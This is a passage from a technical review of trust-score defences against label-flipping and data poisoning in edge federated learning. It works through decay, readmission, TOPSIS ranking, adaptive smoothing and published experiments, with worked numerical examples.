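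$$T = \frac{0.01 \times 1.8 + 0.14 \times 1.8 + 0.85 \times 2.8}{6.4} = 0.41.$$

An unsatisfactory round would have lowered the trust score to 0.28. Trust can't rise above 0.85 on this scale, so a threshold from another system would mean something different here.

### Absence

Edge devices often miss rounds, and scoring systems treat the gap in different ways. Muñoz-González and colleagues leave the score unchanged. In the system of Jøsang and Haller, the counts of good and bad rounds keep shrinking during the absence, so the score drifts back towards its starting value. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score of a client with seven good rounds and one bad would fall from 0.80 to 0.72 after ten empty periods. The score of a client with one good round and seven bad would rise from 0.20 to 0.28, so an attacker could improve a bad score by waiting.

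Shrestha (2026), in *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems*, proposes a decay that only lowers trust:

$$T(t) = T(t_0)\,e^{-\lambda (t-t_0)},$$

where $t_0$ is the client's last active round and $\lambda$ is now the rate of decay. Clients with a trust of at least 0.40 may join every round, those between 0.25 and 0.40 are on probation and may join every other round, and the server suspends the rest for two rounds. A later experimental paper, *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, sets the decay rate at 0.02 and the starting trust at 0.60. With these numbers, a client that leaves immediately after joining would be on probation after 21 rounds. If rounds took ten seconds, a car that was out of range for three and a half minutes would lose full access without having sent a single bad update.

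Decay towards the starting value seems fairer, since a missing client provides no evidence of honesty or malice. A server could shrink only the good counts so that attackers don't benefit from the decay, but an honest client would then keep any bad mark it received by mistake.

In some designs these rules matter less than they appear to. In the experimental paper, the server recalculates a returning client's trust mostly from that round's signals, and the decayed value does not enter the formula. Decay could have affected which clients the server admitted, but the experiment chose them at random. This may help explain why memory made so little difference. With 20 per cent of clients flipping every label in every round, accuracy on MNIST was 98.39 per cent when the server weighted clients by the current round's score alone and 98.41 per cent when it weighted them by dynamic trust. A record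 of past behaviour is also least useful against attackers who, like these, behave the same way in every round.

### Recovery, newcomers and readmission

Trust recovers slowly even under a symmetric rule. In the three-level system, one unsatisfactory round lowers a client's trust from 0.85 to 0.77, and the client then needs seven satisfactory rounds to regain half of the loss.

Other designs deliberately make trust harder to gain than to lose. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) adds a small amount to a client's reputation after a good round and subtracts a larger amount after a suspicious one. If the amounts were 0.02 and 0.10, one suspicious round would cancel five good ones, and a client's reputation would fall over time if the server flagged more than a sixth of the client's updates.

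Honest clients with unusual data can exceed that limit. In the peer-relative experiment, screening rejected 23 per cent of honest updates when client data differed strongly. With the example amounts above, a typical honest client in that experiment would eventually lose all its reputation. The size of the penalty should therefore depend on how often the server's check rejects honest updates.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after a good one, up to a maximum of 1. One good round more than makes up for one bad one, and reputation declines over time only if more than 53 per cent of a client's rounds are bad, although the paper describes the penalty as severe. One reason to be lenient is that the system hides individual updates to protect privacy, so the server can judge only the combined model and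 penalises every client that trained in a bad round.

The test had 12 clients, one of them malicious, and six trained in each round. If the server drew clients evenly and every round with the attacker failed, 45 per cent of the rounds an honest client trained in would fail, which is just low enough for its reputation to recover. With two attackers, the share would be 73 per cent, and honest clients would lose reputation too, though more slowly than the attackers.

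The starting score determines how much an attacker gains by returning under a new identity. Jøsang and Ismail had noted this weakness in online marketplaces. In the smoothing example, a newcomer starts with a trust of 1 and stays above the threshold after one score of 0.2. An attacker with enough new identities could therefore get a harmful update accepted in every round.

A neutral start of 0.5 would prevent this, but an honest newcomer with perfect scores would be at 0.65 after its first round and would not pass the threshold until its second. A car that sends only one update before leaving the area would never count. Jøsang and Haller suggest giving newcomers the community's current average, raised or lowered to make entry easier or harder. None of these choices solves the identity problem. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to address it.

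An excluded client can be readmitted only if the server keeps scoring it. In the smoothing example, the client with a trust of 0.592 would rise to 0.71 and then 0.80 after two perfect rounds. It would use energy and bandwidth to train and upload in both rounds, even though the server would discard the first update. If the server stops selecting excluded clients and leaves their scores unchanged, exclusion is permanent in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal a high-risk decision, and note that the alternative, periodically clearing the list of suspects, depends heavily on how often the server clears it.

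### Weighting, exclusion and partial inclusion

Weighting limits attackers only if their trust is far below everyone else's. If a share $q$ of clients is malicious and all clients would otherwise count equally, the attackers' share of the total weight is

$$\frac{q\,T_m}{q\,T_m + (1-q)\,T_h},$$

where $T_m$ and $T_h$ are the average trust of malicious and honest clients. In the experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, three of ten clients flipped the labels of one class and held 34.3 per cent of the weight under plain averaging. FLTrust gave them an average score of 0.227, against 0.413 for honest clients, which reduced their share only to 19.0 per cent. To get it down to 1 per cent, their trust would have had to be about 42 times lower than that of honest clients.

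Weighting worked better in the peer-relative experiment because the scores were further apart. With moderately different client data, honest clients ended with a trust of about 0.48 and attackers with about 0.03. At those values, the malicious clients, which made up 20 per cent of the total, would have about 1.5 per cent of the weight. A smoothed score takes time to fall that far. The client in the earlier example still has a trust of 0.592 after two bad rounds. Alongside nine fully trusted clients, it would keep about 6 per cent of the weight, compared with 10 per cent if all clients were weighted equally.

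Excluding an update removes its remaining influence but makes each mistake more harmful. When client data differed strongly in the same experiment, screening excluded 89 per cent of malicious updates and 23 per cent of honest ones. Accuracy was 95.3 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent for trust weighting alone. Screening may still be worth the lower accuracy where accepting an update has other consequences, such as payment for each contribution.

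Partial inclusion combines the two. Younesi and colleagues describe three tiers around a threshold $\Theta$. A client with reputation $R$ has full weight if $R$ is at least $\Theta$, a weight of $R/\Theta$ if $R$ is at least $\Theta/2$ but below $\Theta$, and no weight if $R$ is below $\Theta/2$. With a threshold of 0.6, a reputation of 0.45 gives a weight of 0.75, 0.30 gives 0.5, and 0.29 gives 0. The middle tier lets honest clients with reduced reputations keep contributing, but it also gives any attacker in that tier at least half weight.

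Zhang and colleagues also exclude clients below a trust threshold, then weight the others to limit the damage if a trusted client turns malicious. When privacy protection hides individual updates, the server can't weight or exclude them after training. Assumpcao and Villas instead use reputation to set the probability that the server selects a client for training.

### What can adapt

The smoothing factor is the easiest part to make adaptive. Shepherd and colleagues halve it in each round in which clients' scores vary widely, to keep trust steadier, and otherwise raise it by 0.05 so that trust responds faster. In their simulation, accuracy was 67.4 per cent with plain averaging, 75.1 with a fixed factor of 0.3 and 77.6 with the adaptive factor. They do not report how much these results varied between runs.

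The rule has a serious weakness, because an attack itself makes scores vary. Suppose a client's score drops to 0.2 and the variation stays high, so the factor halves each round, to 0.15, then 0.075, and so on. The client's trust falls from 1 to 0.88, then 0.83, and levels off at about 0.78, above the exclusion threshold of 0.75. A fixed factor of 0.3 would have excluded the client in the second round. Setting a minimum value for the factor would prevent this problem.

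The threshold can also change between rounds. Younesi and colleagues raise it as the model settles, which makes sense because flipped labels do the most damage late in training. However, their formula also lowers the threshold when the share of suspicious updates rises. If the threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.3 during a heavy attack, a client with a reputation of 0.2 would go from exclusion to two thirds of full weight. This may protect honest clients during a burst of false alarms, but it also lets in more attackers during a heavy attack.

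A third option is to change how much each signal counts. FLARE combines three signals: how closely a client's update resembles its own earlier ones, how far it is from the other updates in the round, and how regularly the client takes part. The server gives more weight to signals that vary widely between clients and that separate previously trusted clients from previously suspicious ones. If those earlier judgements were wrong, this weighting can strengthen the signal that caused the mistake. The first signal also only detects changes in behaviour, so a client that flips the same labels from the start may look consistent.

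*Fed-DTB* (Alruwaili, Islam and Gondal, 2025) adjusts the weights of seven factors for vehicles, including network status, energy use, compliance with traffic rules and intrusion-detector alerts. For example, it gives alerts more weight during an attack. Most of these factors measure whether a vehicle is dependable, which is useful for choosing participants but provides little evidence about whether its labels are correct. A vehicle whose owner mislabels data could still have a good connection, a full battery and no alerts.

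Finally, the server can learn the trust policy from experience. *FedMHAR* (2026), a system for recognising human activities from several kinds of sensor, does this with reinforcement learning. Its policy keeps a beta distribution for each client, doubles the means and converts them into shares with a softmax. If nine clients had a mean of 0.9 and one had 0.1, the last would get 2.2 per cent. The system then blends in a preference for more accurate clients, smooths the result over rounds and applies a minimum so that no client loses all its influence. That minimum protects honest clients with difficult data, but it also guarantees an attacker some weight.

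*FedMHAR* also sends the trust value back to the clients, where a lower value makes their training steps smaller. If an attacker can only falsify a client's data, the smaller steps would reduce the effect of the false labels on that client's update. An attacker who controls the client's software could ignore the trust value.

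## How do the adaptive trust frameworks designed for edge computing work?

Paul Shepherd, Tasos Dagiuklas and colleagues at London South Bank University and elsewhere have developed a series of trust frameworks for MEC that combine many of the parts described so far. The server checks every client in every round, merges several measurements into one trust score, smooths the score over time and leaves out clients whose trust falls too low.

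### Checking the data before the model

Hathout, Shepherd and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Trust Management for Data Poisoning Attacks in MEC-Based FL Infrastructures*, propose a zero-trust framework whose clients are edge nodes, which are machines at the edge of the network that train on local data. The framework validates each node's data before every training round and also checks the node's model. Only nodes that pass these checks contribute to the global model.

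Hathout and colleagues report that the framework reduces the impact of malicious nodes and keeps the global model accurate even when many nodes are malicious. The significance of this result depends on the proportion of malicious nodes, since in experiments by Rahman and colleagues, plain averaging withstood label flipping by 10 per cent of clients but not by 40 per cent.

Most defences wait for an update, so checking the data first is unusual. A node that fails the check doesn't use energy on training. The check can also examine labels directly, which is useful because flipped labels may barely change the update of a large network.

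The check has to read the training data, which federated learning is designed to keep from the server. If the node runs the check itself, it can catch an outsider who feeds it false readings, but not an attacker who controls its software, because that attacker can run the check on a clean copy of the data and train on a poisoned one. Hardware attestation could prove that the node ran the genuine check, but the attested software would also have to do the training, or the attacker could still switch datasets after the check. If the server runs the check, it needs at least a sample of the data, which gives up some privacy.

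A check must also use more than summary statistics. Suppose a roadside camera holds 600 images of cars, 300 of lorries and 100 of buses. If an attacker relabels every car as a lorry, the counts change to 0, 900 and 100, which is easy to notice. But if the attacker relabels 300 of the cars as lorries and all 300 lorries as cars, the counts stay the same even though 60 per cent of the labels are false. Detecting this requires comparing the images with their labels, using a model or a person that can already classify the images correctly.

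The model check therefore matters most when the attacker controls the node. *Integrating a Zero-Trust Adaptive Security Framework in Edge Based Federated Learning* (Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related framework that relies only on such evidence. The framework continually verifies clients' behaviour and includes only reliable clients in the average.

### Turning several measurements into one score

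*Agentic Trust Coordination for Federated Learning through Adaptive Thresholding* (Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring system called Adaptive Trust Score Scaling System Filtering (ATSSSF). The system ranks clients with a method called TOPSIS and then smooths the results. It runs on the server, adds no communication and leaves the clients' training unchanged.

TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) is a method that Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon developed in 1981 for choosing between options that differ on several criteria, such as the price and reliability of machines. It compares each option with an ideal one, which combines the best value found on each criterion, and an anti-ideal one, which combines the worst. An option scores well if it is close to the ideal and far from the anti-ideal.

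For trust scoring, the options are clients. Write $x_{ij}$ for client $i$'s value on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ for the weight of that criterion. The server first puts the criteria on a common scale:

$$v_{ij} = w_j\,\frac{x_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_{kj}^2}}.$$

It then finds the best and worst scaled value on each criterion, measures each client's straight-line distance $D_i^+$ from the best point and $D_i^-$ from the worst, and calculates the score

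$$C_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}.$$

Suppose the server compares three cameras, of which A and B are honest and M is malicious. It compares them on accuracy, where higher is better, and loss, where lower is better, and gives each criterion a weight of 0.5.

| Camera | Accuracy | Loss | Scaled accuracy | Scaled loss | Distance from best | Distance from worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
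| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.346 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.396 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.327 | 0.154 | 0.043 | 0.353 | 0.89 |
| M | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.154 | 0.462 | 0.396 | 0 | 0.00 |

A leads on both criteria, so its position is the best point, and M's is the worst. B is close to A and gets a high score. The ranking is right in this case if the figures are true. If the cameras report their own accuracy and loss, M can fake its figures.

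ATSSSF doesn't fix the weights in advance. It derives them from entropy, a measure of how evenly a criterion's values are spread over the clients. For $N$ clients,

$$p_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}}{\sum_k x_{kj}}, \qquad e_j = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_i p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1-e_j}{\sum_k (1-e_k)}.$$

If all clients have the same value on a criterion, its entropy is 1 and its weight is 0, because it can't be used to tell them apart. The more the values differ, the greater the weight. In the example, accuracy gets a weight of 0.22 and loss gets 0.78, because loss varies more. B's score is still 0.89.

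A criterion may vary for reasons unrelated to honesty. Shepherd and colleagues list consistent participation among the signals trust systems commonly use. At the edge, participation varies greatly between a fixed camera and a passing car. For example, a server might score three clients on accuracy and on the share of recent rounds they took part in.

| Client | Accuracy | Rounds attended | Score, equal weights | Score, entropy weights |
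|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, often out of range | 0.90 | 10% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Honest, always in range | 0.85 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Malicious, always in range | 0.40 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Entropy weighting gives participation 82 per cent of the weight, and the most accurate client gets the lowest score. The malicious client scores 0.88 because it is always connected. An attacker whose devices stay plugged in would get this benefit without any extra effort. The choice of criteria therefore matters at least as much as the formula that combines them, and a criterion that reflects a device's circumstances should probably have a fixed, low weight or none.

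### Scores that depend on who else is present

TOPSIS scores clients only relative to one another. If one client is best and another worst on every criterion, they score 1 and 0, however small the gap between them. The table shows how this affects trust scores when C, an honest camera whose images are a little harder, replaces the malicious camera in the first example. The last column instead uses fixed reference points, with an accuracy of 1 and a loss of 0 as the ideal and an accuracy of 0 and a loss of 2 as the anti-ideal.

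| Camera | Accuracy | Loss | TOPSIS score beside M | TOPSIS score beside C | Score with fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| C, honest | 0.80 | 0.50 | not present | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| M, malicious | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.00 | not present | 0.40 |

C gets a score of 0, as the attacker did, although it recognises 80 per cent of its images. B's score drops from 0.89 to 0.50, although B has not changed. A single client joining or leaving can therefore change all the other clients' trust scores, and clients in a mobile network join and leave all the time.

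The order of two clients can also change when a third joins, which decision analysts call rank reversal. Suppose A has an accuracy of 0.90 and a loss of 0.60, while B has 0.80 and 0.30. With equal weights and no other clients, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.84. Now a faulty client joins with an accuracy of 0.50 and a loss of 6. This widens the range of losses so much that the difference between A and B almost vanishes on that measure, and A now scores 0.95 and B 0.93. With entropy weights, B would stay ahead, but A would still rise to about 0.95. One very bad client can therefore give a mediocre one a high score, so a broken sensor could help a moderate attacker avoid detection.

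*TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) reports that earlier work traced rank reversal to two steps of the calculation, the scaling and the choice of ideal points, because both depend on which options are in the set. The remedy is to fix both in advance, as in the last column of the table. Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, show how the distances and the final ratio also contribute, and identify four scenarios in which reversal is unavoidable. A server that uses the standard method is therefore likely to produce some reversals.

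Fixed points cause a problem in federated learning that they don't cause in choosing a machine. The model is poor at the start of training, so every honest client does badly on an absolute scale. A camera with an accuracy of 0.30 and a loss of 1.80 would score 0.22 on the fixed scale above, even if it was the best in the network at that stage. Relative scores adjust automatically as the model improves, whereas fixed scores need a rising threshold. The server can't simply take the points from the first round's clients, because an attacker among them could distort the scale from then on. *TOPSIS-RAD* raises the same concern about outliers in the initial set.

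### The threshold and the cap of three

The bone-healing study uses ATSSSF with the starting trust of 1 and the exclusion threshold of 0.75 described in the previous section. The server readmits clients once their trust recovers and excludes at most three in any round.

A threshold of 0.75 is too high for raw TOPSIS scores. Suppose an honest client scores 0.5 each round, halfway between the best and the worst. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, its trust would fall to 0.85 after one round and 0.745 after two, which is already below the threshold. The scaling step in ATSSSF may reduce this problem if it raises the scores before smoothing. Without such scaling, many honest clients would qualify for exclusion, and only the cap would keep them in.

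When more than three clients are below the threshold, the threshold no longer affects which clients are removed. If the server then drops the three with the lowest trust, it removes three clients in each such round, whether or not any of them is malicious. The earlier method of dropping a fixed number of clients after a validation test has the same weakness.

The cap also limits how well the defence can work against many attackers. The table assumes 100 clients of equal weight and perfect scoring, so all three excluded clients are attackers.

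| Attackers among 100 clients | Attackers left in the round | Their share of the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 20 | 17 | 17.5% |
| 40 | 37 | 38.1% |

With 20 attackers, their influence can fall at best from 20 to 17.5 per cent. Rahman and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy between 10 and 20 per cent of flipped labels, so a change of 2.5 percentage points would hardly affect accuracy. If the cap applied only to new exclusions and earlier ones stayed in force, perfect scoring could remove all 20 attackers in seven rounds.

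A cap of three is less restrictive for an edge server with ten clients. The server can remove three attackers, the most that Krum can tolerate in a group of that size, but it can also discard 30 per cent of the clients when all of them are honest. A cap set as a share of the clients would behave more consistently across networks, though whoever sets it has to guess the number of attackers.

### When the smoothing factor keeps halving

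In the previous section's example, a client with a steady score of 0.2 escaped exclusion because the adaptive version of ATSSSF kept halving the smoothing factor. All the later rounds together then had too little weight to outweigh the client's history.

If the factor in round $i$ is $\alpha_i$ and the client scores $s$ every time, its trust after $k$ rounds is

$$T_k = s + (T_0 - s)\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\alpha_i).$$

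With a constant factor, the product shrinks towards zero and trust approaches $s$. If the factor instead starts at 0.3 and halves before each update, its values (0.15, 0.075, 0.0375 and so on) add up to only 0.3, and the product never falls below about 0.729. Even after thousands of bad rounds, the client's original trust would still have a weight of about 73 per cent in its current trust. If a client starts with a trust of 1 and scores 0.2 in every round, its trust never falls below about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.783.

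Under these conditions, any client that scores above about 0.08 is never excluded. Even a client that scores 0 in every round would contribute to three rounds before its trust dropped below 0.75 in the fourth.

This result holds only if the client's trust is at least 0.955 when it starts to misbehave and the server halves the factor before applying the first bad score. Newcomers meet the first condition because they start at 1, but an established client with a trust of 0.90 would fall to 0.71 and be excluded. If the server instead applies the first bad score with the full factor of 0.3, trust falls to 0.76 in that round and 0.68 in the next, which is low enough for exclusion.

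Finally, the variation has to stay high throughout. After one round of low variation, the factor rises to about 0.05 and the client's trust drops from 0.783 to 0.754. Another bad round lowers the trust to 0.740, below the threshold, even if the factor has halved again.

An attack alone can maintain the variation in scores. If one client in 100 scores 0.2 and the rest score 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.07, but if 20 clients score 0.2, it rises to 0.28. The rule is therefore more likely to slow the server's reaction when there are more attackers.

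TOPSIS makes this worse because it spreads out the scores of any group. In the earlier tables, the scores of A, B and the malicious M had a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.41 when the honest C replaced M. Variation in the raw scores is therefore a poor sign of whether anything is wrong, and it could stay high in a network with no attackers.

The same freeze can keep honest clients out. Suppose a temporary sensor fault lowers a camera's trust to 0.60, and the camera then works perfectly. If the factor starts at 0.3 and keeps halving, the camera's trust will level off at 0.71, and the server will not readmit it until the variation subsides. Under these conditions, a camera would need to start with a trust of at least 0.66 to return.

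A lower bound on the smoothing factor solves both problems, because the product then goes to zero. The table shows how soon the server would exclude the client in the main example. That client starts with a trust of 1 and scores 0.2 in every round while the variation stays high.

| Lowest value allowed for the smoothing factor | Round of exclusion |
|---|---|
| No lower bound | never |
| 0.01 | 12th |
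| 0.05 | 5th |
| 0.10 | 4th |
| 0.30 (fixed factor) | 2nd |

A bound of 0.05 or 0.10 keeps some of the steadiness that the rule is meant to provide.

### The bone-healing experiment

The bone-healing study tested these ideas by estimating the stage of healing from spectral features, which summarise how a bone responds to vibration at different frequencies. It used Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, to simulate 100 clients, some of them unreliable, and trained a small neural network for 500 rounds.

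| Method | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.4% | |
| ATSSSF | 73.8% | 6.4 points |
| ATSSSF with a fixed smoothing factor | 75.1% | 1.3 points |
| ATSSSF with an adaptive smoothing factor | 77.6% | 2.5 points |

Most of the improvement came from ranking and filtering the clients, before any smoothing. The adaptive factor did better than the fixed one, so the freeze described above can't have seriously hurt the results here. Perhaps the scores were often stable enough for the factor to recover, or the faults were brief, in which case slow-moving trust would have helped. The 2.5-point gain is also small enough that it needs to be confirmed with repeated runs.

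The first gain is surprisingly large given the cap. Three clients out of 100 have about 3 per cent of the weight in a plain average, and flipped labels at that level usually do almost no harm. Since removing the unreliable clients added more than six points, their updates were probably far more disruptive than those of a typical label flipper. The faults were synthetic, and the result is better evidence about coping with broken or erratic clients than about resisting data poisoning.

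The study also did not compare ATSSSF with Krum or any similar rule. The median and the trimmed mean handle disruptive updates well when clients have similar data, and they need no trust scores. The experiment shows that filtering beat plain averaging on this task, but not whether the ranking, smoothing and memory did better than a much simpler defence would have.

### A control loop around the trust score

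Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits in their 2026 paper on industrial networks. ATSSSF uses an exclusion threshold and smoothing parameters set by hand, and its rules react to individual measurements. As a result, the server may respond late, repeatedly exclude and readmit the same clients, or fail to distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting change.

The proposed Agentic Trust Control Loop supervises the trust system without replacing its scores. "Agentic" means that the server observes the training, infers its condition and chooses an action. It chooses by simple rules, and the design deliberately leaves out large language models. The server must be trustworthy.

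In each round, the server measures how similar each client's update is to the others, how much the client's updates fluctuate and how consistently it takes part. The server revises the trust scores, then uses the trend in the global model's loss and the spread of trust among clients to assign the training to one of three states.

| State | When it applies | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The server detects neither instability nor recovery | Combines updates using the current trust settings |
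| Degraded | Trust, fluctuations and the loss trend indicate instability | Changes the threshold and smoothing factor, and temporarily excludes clients with low trust |
| Stabilising | Trust and the loss trend indicate recovery | Gradually relaxes both settings and reinstates excluded clients |

A single noisy update from a camera in heavy rain might leave the state at normal, while several rounds of erratic updates and rising loss would change it to degraded. Looking at trends gives the server a better chance of telling a passing fault from an attack, but it has to wait for a trend to develop. If a car sends only one update before leaving the area, the server can't measure fluctuation or consistency.

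The published algorithm gives no numerical test for instability or recovery. It also doesn't specify whether the server should raise or lower the threshold and smoothing factor in the degraded state, or by how much. An implementation that halved the smoothing factor without a lower bound would have the same problem as before.

Label flipping may not trigger the loop. When attackers relabel one class out of ten, the overall loss may rise only slightly. If they have flipped the same labels since the first round, their updates may not fluctuate unusually. The state could then remain normal while the model steadily fails on the chosen class. Tracking the loss for each class would help, but the server would need labelled examples or reports from the clients to calculate it.

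Readmission could also undo a successful defence. Suppose the server excludes three malicious clients and the global loss falls. The loop detects recovery, enters the stabilising state and reinstates them. The loss rises again, and the server has to exclude them a second time. The recovery test takes trust scores into account, but the algorithm doesn't make each client's return depend on its own score. The server could avoid this cycle by continuing to score excluded clients and readmitting each one only when its own score has recovered.

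Shepherd and colleagues have not yet run the full experiments. Their graphs show the results they expect based on earlier work with ATSSSF, including better accuracy under heavier attacks and fewer cycles of exclusion and readmission. Whether those cycles become rarer will depend largely on the implementation's readmission rule.

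## How much do trust scores help against attackers who do not adapt?

Most experiments on trust scores use attackers who behave the same way throughout training, whatever the server does. These attackers are the easiest to score correctly, so the results are probably close to the best a trust system can achieve. Shrestha and Joshi's *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* provides the most useful comparison because it tests weighting, memory and screening in separate steps.

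### Weighting, memory and screening compared

Shrestha and Joshi divided MNIST among 50 clients, ten of which relabelled every digit as the next one. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked ten clients at random. They ran each method with the same five random seeds. For each seed, all methods had the same data, attackers and client selections, so none had an easier run.

Plain averaging and a trimmed mean served as baselines without trust scores. Current-score weighting gives each client a weight based only on its latest update. Dynamic trust adds other signals and evidence from earlier rounds. The full method also screens out bad updates before weighting the rest.

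To calculate the current score, the server measures how much each client's update changes accuracy on 1,000 validation images. It then compares that change, $g_i$, with those of the other clients in the round:

$$z_i = \frac{g_i - \text{median}(g)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(g)}.$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, or the typical distance of the clients' changes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A logistic function converts $z_i$ into a utility score $A_i$ between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for the median client.

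Suppose five cameras send updates, including an honest one that films almost only lorries at a depot. The median change is 0 and the MAD is 0.4 percentage points.

| Camera | Change in validation accuracy (points) | $z$ | Utility score | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | +0.67 | 0.66 | accepted |
| B | +0.2 | +0.34 | 0.58 | accepted |
| C | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | accepted |
| Depot | −1.2 | −2.02 | 0.12 | accepted |
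| Malicious | −3.0 | −5.06 | 0.01 | rejected |

This screen rejects an update for low utility only if $z$ is below −3.5, so the depot camera keeps a small influence. A rule that every update must improve accuracy would exclude the camera.

Dynamic trust combines four signals:

$$T_i = 0.40A_i + 0.20C_i + 0.30D_i + 0.10U_i.$$

$C_i$ is a smoothed average of the client's utility scores, and $U_i$ is the share of the last ten rounds the client took part in. $D_i$ is high if the update points in the same direction as the round's median update and isn't unusually large. Clients whose utility improves get a small bonus. The screen also rejects updates with $D_i$ below 0.55.

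The table gives accuracy at the end of training and averaged over all rounds. "Moderate" and "severe" describe how much the clients' mixes of digits differ.

| Method | Moderate, final | Moderate, average | Severe, final | Severe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8% | 80.7% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 86.1% | 89.4% | 82.2% |
| Current-score weighting | 98.4% | 95.1% | 96.5% | 89.1% |
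| Dynamic trust | 98.4% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 88.2% |
| Trust with screening | 98.4% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 86.6% |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.6 per cent on the moderately different data, so all three trust methods prevented nearly all of the damage there. Weighting alone achieved this while accepting every malicious update.

The final accuracy figures exaggerate the benefit of trust scores. Under moderate differences, plain averaging's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 33 points between seeds, but its average accuracy over training varied by only 3 points. This could happen if, for example, four runs ended near 88 per cent and one ended near 14 per cent after a bad draw of clients. The gap of about 14 points in average accuracy is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than the 26-point gap at the end.

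The attackers were also easy to identify. Their trust fell to about 0.03, of which participation alone would account for about 0.02, so they must have scored close to zero on everything else. This is unsurprising, because they mislabel every image they hold.

The trimmed mean was a weak baseline in this test. With ten updates, it discards one value at each end, but 65 per cent of rounds include at least two attackers. Trimming contributed even less to the full method. The server trims 10 per cent of the accepted updates from each end and rounds down, so it trims nothing when it accepts fewer than ten. At the acceptance rates under moderate differences, all ten updates would pass the screen in only about one round in 30, so in nearly every round the full method was a trust-weighted mean without trimming.

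### Does memory improve the result?

Memory added almost nothing to final accuracy in this experiment, and dynamic trust was slightly worse on average over training. The comparison is imperfect because dynamic trust also adds the direction, size and participation signals. Its formula also takes 70 per cent of the score from the current round, so memory can do little to help or harm.

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, report a much larger benefit. Their method for 5G and edge networks first finds the geometric median of the clients' models, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A client at distance $\Delta_i$ from that point receives a closeness score of

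$$\phi_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta_i \le T_{\text{low}} \\ \dfrac{T_{\text{high}}-\Delta_i}{T_{\text{high}}-T_{\text{low}}} & \text{if } T_{\text{low}} < \Delta_i < T_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge T_{\text{high}}. \end{cases}$$

The server smooths the closeness $\phi_i$ over time to get a reputation $r_i$, and weights client $i$ by $r_i\phi_i$. With thresholds of 3 and 7, for example, a client at distance 5 has a closeness of 0.5. If its reputation is 0.8, its weight is 0.4.

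In the main test, ten clients trained a simple model to detect attacks in traffic from a private 5G network. Seven were malicious, and their attacks included flipped labels, backdoors, random noise and reversed updates. The table gives accuracy after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs. Bulyan combines a selection step like Krum's with a trimmed mean.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closeness and reputation | 98.7% |
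| Closeness only | 84.8% |
| Reputation only | 78.5% |
| Bulyan | 96.2% |
| FLTrust | 74.0% |
| Median | 71.2% |
| Plain averaging | 47.3% |
| Krum | 23.7% |

Sheikhi and colleagues conclude that a server needs both the current round's evidence and a record of earlier rounds. But the formula suggests a simpler explanation for part of the 14-point gain over closeness alone. If a client behaves the same way in every round, its reputation settles at its closeness, $\phi_i$, so its weight settles at $\phi_i^2$. If three honest clients have a closeness of 1 and seven attackers have 0.3, the attackers hold 41 per cent of the total weight when the server uses closeness alone, but 17 per cent when it uses closeness squared. A server could square closeness without any record of earlier rounds, but the experiment didn't test this.

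The success against seven attackers out of ten also depends on the attackers sending different models. If all seven had sent the same model, the geometric median would have been that model, and the three honest clients would have been the outliers. Attackers who all flip the same labels would be closer to that case than the mixture of attackers in the test.

The method is also sensitive to its thresholds. Accuracy stayed at 98.7 per cent for several settings with an upper threshold of 6 or 7, but dropped to between 55 and 73 per cent when it was 20. Sheikhi and colleagues attribute the drop to excluding too many honest clients. But under their formula, a higher threshold accepts more distant updates, so it more likely let attackers in. An operator would need to know roughly how far apart honest models are before setting the upper threshold.

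The paper calls all its gains significant, but six of the nine p-values it reports are above the usual threshold of 0.05. Its results for the trimmed mean are arithmetically impossible, because a precision of 92 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent imply an accuracy of at least 46 per cent, and the paper reports 23 per cent. The large benefit from memory is therefore much less certain than the small standard deviations suggest.

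### Honest clients that screening rejects

Many of the drawbacks of screening do not show up in accuracy. The next table gives the rejection rates that Shrestha and Joshi measured. The last column is calculated from those rates for a typical round of the attack, which had eight honest clients and two malicious ones.

| Setting | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected | Share of rejected updates that were honest |
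|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers, moderate differences | 10.1% | none present | 100% |
| Attack, moderate differences | 9.7% | 95.8% | 29% |
| Attack, severe differences | 23.1% | 88.6% | 51% |

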